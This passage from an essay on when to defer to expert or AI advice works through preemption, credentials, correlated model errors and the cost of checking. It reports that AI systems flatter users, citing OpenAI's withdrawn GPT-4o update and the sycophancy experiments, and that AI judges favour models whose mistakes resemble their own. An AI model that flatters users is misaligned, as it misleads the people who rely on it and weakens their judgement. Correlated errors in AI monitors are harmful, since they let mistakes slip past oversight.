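The objection is correct, but it has a limit that a small calculation brings out. Suppose the patient thinks it equally likely that X is a good doctor, whose opinion has a ratio of 4, or a useless one, whose opinion is no better than a coin toss. X's recommendation then raises the probability of H from 50 to only 65 per cent. Next she learns that a nurse who has worked with many cardiologists follows X's advice. If this makes her 90 per cent sure that X is good, the probability of H rises to

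0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

So a pure follower has raised the probability by 12 points, as Coady would predict. But no number of such followers can raise it above 80 per cent, the probability she would assign on X's opinion alone if she were certain that X was good. A second independent doctor could raise it further.

Barnett adds that the evidence comes from the follower's choice of leader, not from the follower's agreement on the question. If the patient already knows that the nurse has checked X's record and follows X in everything, she learns nothing more from hearing that the nurse also favours the drug. Goldman's formula still holds on this reading, provided the patient has already taken into account everything the followers know about their leader.

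Coady ends with a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts and a warning about *information cascades*, in which people who decide one after another copy those before them. If the first two diners in a street choose the same restaurant, a third may sensibly ignore a private hunch and join them, and so may everyone after that. The crowd in the restaurant then reflects only what the first two diners knew.

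### When several AI systems agree

A user can put the same question to three AI systems in a minute, but three matching answers don't amount to three independent opinions. Asking the same system three times can reveal random slips, but not an error it makes every time. Systems from different companies are less alike, though their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

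In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

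To see what this can do to a second opinion, imagine two systems that each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly.

| | Unrelated errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the first system gets wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, questions the second also gets wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Of these, questions with the same wrong answer | 13 | 72 |
| Questions both get right | 640 | 720 |
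| Share of matching answers that are right | 98% | 91% |

The last column uses Kim and colleagues' figure of 60 per cent for matching wrong answers, but the figure of 120 is invented. Agreement still raises the user's confidence from 80 per cent to at least 91 in both cases. But someone who assumes the errors are unrelated will expect 13 shared mistakes when there are actually 72.

The same figures apply when one system checks another, if the user investigates every disagreement and accepts the rest. The checker with related errors misses 72 of the first system's 200 mistakes. A weaker checker that is right only 70 per cent of the time but makes unrelated errors would miss about 20. It would also raise 240 false alarms, compared with 80 from the stronger checker, so the better choice depends on how much effort it takes to investigate a false alarm.

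AI systems that grade other systems' work have a related weakness. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that these judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable. If that continues, adding another leading model to the panel will help less each year.

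A different kind of check avoids much of this problem. According to Novaknown's headline, copies of the same AI checked Anthropic's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Those copies could share the author's blind spots, but there is no reason to expect Lean, a proof checker, to make the same mistakes as a language model. For more ordinary questions, a calculator, a database of court decisions or a person who has seen the original evidence can provide a similar check.

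### Credentials

A layperson can look up an expert's degrees, posts and prizes more easily than almost anything else about them. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because people who award a degree agree that the student knows what they consider the basics of the field. Credentials are therefore as vulnerable as any other agreement among experts to the whole field being mistaken, since students may have earned their degrees by learning its mistakes. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, which require many credentials even though Dawes found little scientific support for their claims to expertise.

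Anderson ranks people by how close their expertise is to the question. Leaders in the field whose work others build on rank highest, followed by scientists who still publish in the field, then others trained in it, then scientists with doctorates in other fields. On this scale, a Nobel laureate in physics has no special standing on vaccines.

The ranking helps screen out people with no relevant training, but it is less useful when somebody recruits experts who have it. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of the campaigns to cast doubt on inconvenient science. Such campaigns have also set up institutions and prizes that imitate the established ones. Credentials can also outlast good judgement. Grundmann cites Peter Duesberg, who was a famous virologist before he denied that a virus causes AIDS.

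The two cardiologists probably have similar qualifications, so their credentials won't help the patient choose between them. Credentials would help if the second opinion had come from someone without training in cardiology.

### Interests and flattery

If one expert stands to gain from a particular answer and the other doesn't, Goldman thinks a layperson with nothing else to go on should favour the second. In the cancer-drug research mentioned earlier, 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of company-funded ones. If the two groups studied equally good drugs, which is uncertain, 33 more of every 100 company-funded studies would have reached unfavourable conclusions under nonprofit funding.

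An advisor's interest in the outcome matters less when the advice goes against it. A surgeon who earns money from operations is more believable when she recommends against one. Jon Kåre Time (2025) notes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that having an interest doesn't make someone wrong. The people who know most about a drug may work for its manufacturer.

Sponsors can hide their influence. Levy describes how the tobacco industry paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The findings could be accurate and still draw attention away from cigarettes. Each side in a dispute can also accuse the other of bias. Climate scientists depend on grants, and their opponents say that grants bias them just as oil money biases the other side. Levy doesn't think the two are equivalent, but doubts that a layperson could establish this without help.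 A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to detect, because every expert the layperson consults will have it.

AI systems don't earn fees, but their developers want people to keep using them. Developers also use people's ratings of answers in training, and people tend to like being told they are right. The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

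Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who used a flattering system to discuss a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the system more. A developer that relies on such ratings to improve its product could therefore unintentionally make it more flattering.

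A flattering advisor is a reflector in Goldman's sense, except that it reflects the user. Suppose a system endorses 90 per cent of a user's right opinions and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. It is only about 1.3 times as likely to endorse a right opinion as a wrong one, so its agreement raises the chance that the user is right from 50 to just 56 per cent. Its disagreement is more informative, because it objects to 30 per cent of wrong opinions and only 10 per cent of right ones. An objection therefore lowers the chance that the user is right from 50 to 25 per cent. Users can learn more from such a system by leaving their own opinion out of the question, or by asking twice and claiming to hold a different answer each time. If the system agrees both times, they know not to count its agreement.

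### Can laypeople do this at all?

Goldman thinks the layperson's position is difficult but not hopeless. Anderson is much more optimistic. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge whom to believe about global warming. Her criteria amount to four questions.

1. *Expertise.* How high does the person stand in the ranking of people who know the field?
2. *Honesty.* Do they have a conflict of interest, or a history of plagiarism, faked data or misleading quotation?
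3. *Responsibility.* Do they submit work to other experts, share their data and answer objections?
4. *Consensus.* Do the trustworthy experts agree, according to surveys, reviews of the research and statements by scientific academies?

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until scientists reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few dissent.

A case from South Africa suggests how much such checks can reveal. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki opposed giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. According to Time, the sociologist Harry Collins holds that anyone able to search a medical database could have seen that this argument was weak. By 1999 most papers against AZT were old, and new ones were very rare. A leading critic had also claimed that nobody had ever proved that HIV exists. Noticing these problems took no medical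 training, though it did take some knowledge of how scientists publish and argue.

The criteria work less well when a question is new. Early in an epidemic there may be no reviews or surveys to consult, and people have to decide about a vaccine before experts have settled their disagreements.

Levy thinks philosophers should stop looking for criteria like Goldman's. Experts who judge questions outside their own field, which is known as *epistemic trespassing*, are often wrong. Levy argues that laypeople who try to settle which experts are independent or unbiased are doing much the same, with less training. They can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have. People who trust the well-known universities will trust the experts who work there, and people who trust rival institutions will trust the experts at those institutions. Both groups are checking credentials, so telling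 them to check more carefully won't make them agree.

Psychological research gives this some support. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people decide what to believe. Mercier holds that people already consider a speaker's arguments, past performance, incentives and access to information, and whether the majority agrees. These criteria are very similar to Goldman's. If people use roughly the right criteria and many still trust the wrong experts, a better list is unlikely to help much.

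Levy would rather improve the institutions people rely on. When cities grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations, stock exchanges and new laws made it safer to deal with strangers. Levy wants something similar for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to find than charlatans. Levy admits this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies too much control over what people hear.

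The case against the criteria is strongest for long-running public disputes, where people often try to make the signs of expertise misleading. Nobody is doing that to the patient with two cardiologists. She can ask whether each doctor looked at the trace independently, whether either receives money from the manufacturer, and what the national guideline recommends for someone her age. Levy would rightly reply that she is then also trusting the people who wrote the guideline. But she has to choose between the two recommendations within weeks, and better institutions will take years to build.

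## Deciding how far advice should replace your own judgement

Suppose the patient decides that the cardiologist who recommended the blood thinner is the better of the two. She still has her own reasons to doubt the drug. She feels well, her aunt once bled badly on a similar pill, and she has read that doctors prescribe too much. She could weigh these reasons together with the doctor's advice, following the *total evidence view*, or she could set them aside and simply believe the doctor, which is called preemption.

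### The preemption thesis

In the book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended preemption, the view that an authority's belief gives other people a reason that replaces their own reasons on the question "and is not simply added to them". This reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so if the cardiologist had advised against the drug, the patient would have had just as good a reason to refuse it. Baril notes in a review, also called *Epistemic Authority*, that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

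In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver knows that stopping could make them late and that running the light could lead to a fine, but neither consideration plays a part in the decision.

Zagzebski took the idea of preemption from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that believing an authority involves preemption, but points out that laws and experts work differently. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left creates a new duty, whereas a doctor who calls a drug safe doesn't make it safe, and can only pass on the benefit of existing evidence.

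Zagzebski thinks we should treat someone as an authority if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working the matter out ourselves. Keren replies that this asks too little, because an advisor must be reliable, not only more reliable than the person asking. For example, Al might know that he would probably get an answer wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, would get it wrong only slightly less often. Copying Sue would improve his chances, but he would still have no good reason to believe the answer.

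### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption uses the example of someone who must decide whether to sell some shares and has an advisor who is right more often than they are. Raz argues that this person does best by following the advisor every time, because any compromise between the two judgements would keep some of the person's extra mistakes.

Suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 60 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 54 questions, only the expert on 36, only the layperson on 6, and neither on 4. They therefore disagree on 42.

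| The layperson's policy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use own judgement | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Toss a coin whenever they disagree | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Always follow the expert | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Withhold judgement whenever they disagree | 54 | 4 | 42 |

Tossing a coin feels fair to both sides, but it loses 15 right answers. Zagzebski mentions experiments in which people make a similar mistake. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green on about 75 per cent of the trials, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

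Lackey objects that the argument supports always following the expert, which doesn't require preemption. A layperson could weigh every reason, but give the expert's opinion so much weight that it always wins, and would also get 90 right. This objection seems correct, because the track record can show what the layperson should do, but not whether they should disregard their own reasons when doing it.

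Keren makes a different objection, based on the last row of the table. Someone deciding what to believe, unlike someone who must either sell or keep shares, can withhold judgement. Doing so in every disagreement reduces the wrong answers from 10 to 4 but also loses 36 right ones, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true one is good. This doesn't help the patient much, since she must either take the pills or not.

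### Weighing the expert's answer with one's own

Lackey holds that an expert's testimony is always one piece of evidence among others, as it is for a juror who hears experts from both sides. In the example with 100 questions, weighing the evidence means asking how often the expert is right when the two disagree:

36 / (36 + 6) ≈ 0.86.

When they agree, the figure is 54 / (54 + 4), or 93 per cent. The layperson therefore follows the expert in every case, as Zagzebski recommends, but is 86 per cent confident after a disagreement and 93 per cent confident after an agreement. Someone who preempts is 90 per cent confident in both cases.

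The extra information improves accuracy very little on average, with a Brier score of 0.090 for the person who preempts and 0.089 for the one who weighs. It is more useful for deciding what to check, because 6 of the expert's 10 mistakes are among the 42 disagreements.

These figures assume that the layperson's opinion is independent of the expert's. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend preemption by arguing that it usually isn't. A layperson who learns what an authority believes usually also has reason to think that the authority has already evaluated the layperson's evidence, and done it better. The cardiologist knows that blood thinners sometimes cause serious bleeding and has taken this into account, so if the patient lowers her confidence because of her aunt, she counts the same risk twice. Her disagreement gives her no further evidence, and she should be 90 per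 cent confident whether or not she agrees with the doctor.

On this account, an authority's opinion works as an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to stop using some piece of evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of a man who sees objects that look red and then hears from a colleague that a red lamp is shining on them. The objects' appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, so he doesn't weigh it against what the colleague told him.

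Other philosophers think preemption wastes good reasons. Jäger's survey of the debate, *Epistemic Authority* (2022), reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an expert's word together with a good reason of one's own supports a belief better than the expert's word alone. Defenders of preemption answer that this counts the reason twice if the expert has already used it. Jäger replies that learning that an expert relies on the same reason is new evidence. It is evidence that the reason is good, but I don't see how it justifies more confidence than the expert has. If the cardiologist is 90 per cent sure after considering everything the patient knows, the patient has no grounds for being 95 per cent sure.

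Lackey describes another benefit of keeping one's own reasons. A person who has relied entirely on one authority, and then learns that the authority was a fraud, has nothing else to base a judgement on and has probably missed many chances to hear other views. This is a good argument for continuing to collect reasons, though one can do that and still follow the expert for now.

Keren also defends preemption as part of what trust means. Parents who install hidden cameras as a precaution don't trust the babysitter, and someone who checks a speaker's word against all the other evidence, just in case, doesn't trust the speaker. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that we still have to ask whether it is rational to trust someone so completely.

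### Outrageous advice

A standard objection to preemption uses the case of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. If, as preemption requires, the doctor's word replaces all her own reasons, she seems to have no reason left to refuse. Zagzebski answers that the patient should be more certain that taking the pills is a bad idea than that her doctor is an authority, so she should stop treating the doctor as one. Lackey replies that she can reach this conclusion only by using what she knows about pills, which she is supposed to have set aside.

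Grundmann's solution is to apply preemption only to reasons from the expert's own subject. Jäger lists some reasons that preemption leaves untouched: other experts may disagree, the advice may contradict itself, or it may conflict with another discipline. The pill example fits this quite well, because 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second, and you need only arithmetic, not medicine, to see that nobody could swallow them. Grundmann also discusses five friends who share a restaurant bill of €242. If one of them calculates that each owes €450, the others can reject the answer without redoing the sum, since no share can exceed the total.

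Grundmann adds that outrageous claims are sometimes true. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly round the equator and lifts it evenly, the gap between the rope and the ground will be 12 / (2π), or about 1.9 metres. Most people expect almost no gap. The gap would be the same for a rope round a football. A person who rejected every answer that seemed absurd would reject this correct one.

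It can be hard to say which reasons fall within the expert's subject. If a patient's prescribed dose suddenly rises tenfold, her doubt could count as an amateur medical opinion or as an observation that the new prescription contradicts the last one. She should ring the surgery either way.

Bokros has proposed a model that avoids sorting reasons in this way. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites the model in support of the total evidence view, though it begins close to preemption. The model requires that *if* a person judges someone to be better placed on a question, they defer. They can meet this requirement by giving up their own view and deferring, or by withdrawing their judgement of the other person. They should give up whichever belief was less secure. Suppose the patient thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that she had misjudged her doctor, and a one in a million chance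 that anybody should take 4,000 pills an hour. She should then conclude that she misjudged the doctor, at least on this question.

Bokros's model also provides a reply to Lackey's proposal to follow the expert except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. This improves on always following the expert only if the layperson is right more often than not when certain. Suppose the layperson overrules the expert on 4 of the 100 questions. If the layperson is right on 3 of those, the score rises from the expert's 90 to 92, but if they are right on only 1, it falls to 88. A layperson who can reliably spot the expert's mistakes on some kind of question is the better judge of those questions, and so has no reason to defer on them.

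### Doubts about the expert

People are rarely certain that an advisor knows better, and Bokros's model has a formula for that too. Let w be the probability that the advisor is better placed on the question. The person's new confidence should be

w × (the advisor's confidence) + (1 − w) × (the person's own confidence).

Suppose the patient was 30 per cent sure that the drug was right for her, and the cardiologist is 90 per cent sure. If the patient is 95 per cent certain that the cardiologist knows better, she should now be 87 per cent sure of the drug (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3). If she is only 60 per cent certain, perhaps because the advice came from a stranger who claimed to be a cardiologist, she should be 66 per cent sure.

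Preemption is the case where w is 1. Since w is almost never exactly 1, the model supports the total evidence view in principle, but an ordinary patient with a qualified doctor should behave almost as though Zagzebski were right. The formula averages the two opinions, so its result always lies between them and can't reproduce the increase from 90 to 93 per cent that independent agreement gave in the earlier example. It suits cases where the advisor already has all the person's evidence.

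People who have misplaced their trust from the start are still a problem. Lackey gives the example of someone raised among white supremacists, who may honestly judge that believing the group's leaders is the best way to reach the truth. Jäger points out that these leaders aren't authorities if an authority must actually be better placed to reach the truth, but he admits that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong authority. The total evidence view helps less here than Lackey suggests, because most of the person's other evidence will also come from the group. It does let the person count new evidence against the leaders when they finally meet some.

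### Facts the expert doesn't have

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who collected comparisons of experts and formulas, gave the classic example of when to overrule a good advisor. A formula predicts with 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. If a newly broken leg is 50 times as common among people who stay at home that evening as among those who go to the cinema, the odds of the professor going fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 50, a probability of 15 per cent.

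The broken leg reverses the prediction because the formula didn't include it. The patient may also know something her cardiologist doesn't, perhaps that she takes a nonprescription painkiller every day. Some common painkillers increase the risk of bleeding. She shouldn't just adjust the doctor's recommendation herself, because she doesn't know how much the painkiller matters. Ideally she would believe what the doctor would believe after learning about it, and the easiest way to find that out is to tell the doctor.

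You can't always tell whether an advisor has considered your reasons. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated carefully that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him. He didn't know whether the instructor had considered his calculations, but he knew that the instructor had flown the route many times.

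People probably think they have found a broken leg more often than they have. In the studies that Grove and his colleagues compared, experts seldom beat the formula even when they had more information. A useful test is whether the fact is specific, the advisor probably missed it, and it would clearly matter to the answer. The patient's painkiller passes this test, but her feeling well does not, because her doctor found the irregular rhythm at a routine check-up and knows she has no symptoms.

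### Deferring to AI systems

Lange applies the debate to AI systems that are more reliable than their users. According to *AI preemptionism*, if such a system counts as an authority, its output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger here. Users may assume that the output of a system with an excellent record already reflects everything they know. A system that selects what people read can shape the beliefs by which they would judge it. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons.

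Lange also argues that AI systems show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that would warn a user that a human expert might be wrong. This is too strong as a general claim, since many systems now indicate their confidence, although it is often much too high.

Lange instead proposes that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions. The examples here are for a heart monitor that detects atrial fibrillation.

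| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system | Researchers tested the monitor on adults, and the patient is a child |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The monitor often misreads traces from people with pacemakers |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A cardiologist reads the same trace as normal |
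| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient was shivering during the recording |

Even reliable advisors will disagree fairly often. Two advisors who are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, disagree on 18 of every 100 yes-or-no questions, and each is right in half of those cases. The user then has no reason to prefer either one and needs more information.

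Lange presents this as a total evidence view, because the system's output is one reason among others, but it works much like the view Grundmann defends. Under both, the user follows the authority unless something specific casts doubt on it, and doesn't adjust each answer a little towards their own opinion. Lange thinks the conditions will also keep professionals in practice, since they have to stay alert for exceptions. This may be optimistic, because a doctor will get very little practice if a monitor triggers one of the conditions only twice a year.

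### How people actually weigh advice

Psychologists measure the use of advice in *judge-advisor experiments*. A participant estimates something, such as the year of a historical event, then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates a date as 1840, is advised that it is 1860 and settles on 1846 has moved 6 of the 20 years towards the advice, giving it a weight of 30 per cent. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave their own opinions more weight than the advice, and suggested that this happens because people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making*, by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues (2022), combined many such experiments and found an average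 weight of 39 per cent.

That weight is nearly harmless when the advisor is no better than the person asking. Suppose both typically miss by 30 years and their errors are unrelated. Giving the advice a weight of 39 per cent leaves a typical error of 21.7 years, and the best possible weight, 50 per cent, leaves 21.2. But if the advisor typically misses by only 10 years, a weight of 39 per cent leaves an error of 18.7 years. Following the advisor completely leaves 10, and the best possible weight, now 90 per cent, leaves 9.5. So with a real expert, preemption is almost as good as perfect weighing and far better than the weight people give to advice on average. That average doesn't show how far people discount experts, because people listen more to advisors who seem better informed, and many of the advisors in these experiments were other participants.

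Findings about advice from computers conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

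The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst and his colleagues studied what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, while most of Logg's participants had seen no mistakes. The task matters too. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't require treating them as individuals. Otherwise they tend to prefer a person. Patients could therefore be reluctant to rely on an AI system's diagnosis even when the system has a better record than a doctor.

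### Do people and AI systems do better together?

If people weighed advice well, a person with an AI advisor should usually do at least as well as either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this by combining 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (g = 0.53). The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

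Some of the experiments also measured the AI system working alone. In those, the person and the AI system together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.35). Adding AI to a person usually helped, but using only the better of the two would have helped more.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, includes an example that suggests why. One research team gave people AI advice on several tasks, using the same basic design for each.

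| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overruled the system too often or in the wrong cases, and would have gained 4 points by always following it. People judging the birds apparently knew when to trust themselves. The same pattern appeared across the 106 experiments in that review. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when it was better (g = −0.54). The reviewers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice on it. This fits the objection raised against Lackey's proposal, which is that exceptions help only people who can recognise them.

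The newer figure of −0.35 is less certain than the number of papers suggests. It rests on 171 results from 54 experiments, out of 451 in the whole analysis, and these may not be typical. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use. Without eight outlying experiments, the gap shrinks to −0.20. Comparing each combination with the better partner also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because in small samples one partner will often come out ahead by luck.

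AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for the analysis. The researchers and a second AI system from another company each checked samples of 30 papers at every stage, and the second system found no wrong figures in its sample. The experiments mostly measured performance on a single occasion and don't show whether people who work with AI gain or lose skill over time.

Dividing the work may be better than having both partners do all of it. Combinations did better, by both measures, when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the bird and hotel results. A person who leaves a subtask entirely to a better partner is in effect using preemption for that subtask. People also miss errors in AI advice, but that is a separate problem, and we can't tell from the averages how much of the loss it explains.

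### Understanding and moral judgement

Jäger thinks that people often want understanding as well as a correct answer, which means seeing how the reasons for and against a view fit together. In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he contrasts a "Hobbesian" approach, in which the authority's view replaces the layperson's reasons, with a "Socratic" one, in which the authority helps the layperson put those reasons in their proper place. A maths teacher, for example, wants pupils to find the line where they went wrong rather than discard their working and copy the answer.

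Lackey makes a related point about an oncologist who has seen none of a patient's test results and knows only that a competent colleague diagnosed pancreatic cancer. The oncologist can pass on the diagnosis, which may be reliable, but can't answer the patient's questions about it. An expert in Lackey's sense has to be able to explain a judgement and respond to objections. The patient with atrial fibrillation could follow her doctor's recommendation without an explanation, but having one would help her notice if her circumstances changed in a way that mattered.

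She also has to decide how much a lower risk of stroke matters to her compared with a higher risk of bleeding. The cardiologist knows more than she does about the size of each risk, but not about how much she would mind either outcome.

Deference seems most questionable in ethics. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that it isn't enough to have true moral beliefs. Suppose a woman who has always eaten meat wonders whether it is wrong, and instead of thinking about it, she accepts a trustworthy friend's answer that it is. Hills grants that the woman may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She couldn't justify her choice to others or work out what it implies about wearing leather, and she isn't acting for the reasons that make the choice right. Baril suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be part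 of living well.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, argues that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but there is no independent and uncontroversial way to check who has been right about abortion. Someone looking for a moral expert may therefore just pick a person who already agrees with them.

David Enoch defends deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) by considering the people a mistake would harm. For example, a manager who has to decide whether a dismissal is fair may know from experience that a colleague judges such cases better. If the manager relies on their own judgement anyway, they accept a higher risk of treating the employee unjustly for the sake of their own moral achievement. Paulina Sliwa, also quoted by Lackey, adds that further reflection may not help someone who suspects they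 are biased, because the bias can affect the reflection too.

Enoch's argument is convincing when a person has good grounds for thinking that someone else judges better. McGrath objects that such grounds are hard to find, but they are easier to find for a narrow kind of decision than for morality as a whole. The manager may have had several decisions overturned on appeal and come to agree that they were unfair. That rough track record gives the manager a reason to ask the colleague before deciding. The manager can still ask for the colleague's reasons, and may need them to explain the decision to the employee.

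## Calculating whether, and how much, to check

Someone who has decided to follow an advisor can still check an answer before acting on it. Most checks of a good advisor find no errors, so checking is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching the few errors outweighs the effort of all the checks.

### A rule for a single check

Suppose a charity's bookkeeper asks an AI system to prepare a page of figures for the annual report. Measure every cost in minutes, and let

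- q be the probability that the page contains an error,
- L the loss if the error escapes into the printed report,
- r the cost of repairing an error found in time,
- s the probability that a check finds an error if there is one, and
- c the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected cost is qL. With one, the bookkeeper always spends c, and then pays r for an error the check finds or L for one it misses. The expected cost is

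c + q × s × r + q × (1 − s) × L.

This is less than qL, and the check pays, when

q × s × (L − r) > c.

Suppose a missed error takes 600 minutes to correct, an error found in time takes 10, and a 15-minute check finds 80 per cent of errors. Checking a page then saves time overall if q, the probability that the page contains an error, is more than 15 / (0.8 × 590), or about 3.2 per cent. If 10 per cent of pages contain an error, a 15-minute check saves an average of about 47 minutes of correction. If 1 per cent do, it saves less than 5.

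Someone who can't easily put a number on the loss can also use the rule to work out how large the loss must be to justify checking. Suppose the patient with atrial fibrillation thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her doctor's recommendation is wrong and a 50 per cent chance that a second doctor would notice the error. If the second appointment takes half a day, it is worthwhile as long as she would give up more than 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5), or 20 days, to avoid the wrong treatment. She may find it easier to decide whether she would give up 20 days than to say how many days avoiding a stroke is worth.

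A check can also flag a right answer. If it does so with probability f, and each false alarm costs w, the check pays when

q × s × (L − r) > c + (1 − q) × f × w.

If the bookkeeper's check flags 10 per cent of correct pages and each false alarm wastes 30 minutes, the break-even error rate rises from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent. False alarms do more damage when they lead people to replace a right answer with a wrong one. If this happens to 5 per cent of correct pages and wastes 600 minutes each time, the break-even rate is 9 per cent.

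False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms as the advisor improves. At the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, checking 1,000 pages from an advisor who errs on 10 per cent of them produces 80 real alarms and 45 false ones. If the advisor errs on only 1 per cent, checking produces 8 real alarms and about 50 false ones.

Finding an error helps only if somebody corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme. In its standard case, the AI system flags 80 per cent of the errors it can detect and human reviewers correct 80 per cent of those flagged, so s is 64 per cent for those errors. Using AI-guided review alone, 21 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected every real error flagged, and 17 did when reviewers corrected 60 per cent.

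### Accepting, checking or working alone

The bookkeeper could also prepare the page without help. Suppose this takes 90 minutes and the bookkeeper makes an error on 2 per cent of pages. The expected time is then 90 + 0.02 × 600 = 102 minutes. The table compares this with the other two options, leaving out false alarms and the short time it takes to ask the AI system.

| Advisor's error rate | Accept unchecked | Check | Work alone |
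|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **6** | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 60 | **28** | 102 |
| 70% | 420 | 105 | **102** |

Checking takes so little time here that working alone is better only if the advisor is wrong more than two times in three. If the check took 80 minutes, using and checking an advisor who errs 10 per cent of the time would take 93 minutes in total, on average, and save the bookkeeper only 9. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, makes the ratio of checking time to working time the main test of whether a tool is worth buying. A tool that copies fields out of documents is worth buying even if somebody reviews everything it produces, but a tool that makes judgements may not be, because reviewing a judgement takes nearly as long as making it. The paper therefore advises buyers to ask whether a system can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations,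 instead of how accurate it is. That is good advice for a firm that has to review everything, but anyone else still needs to consider accuracy when deciding whether to review at all.

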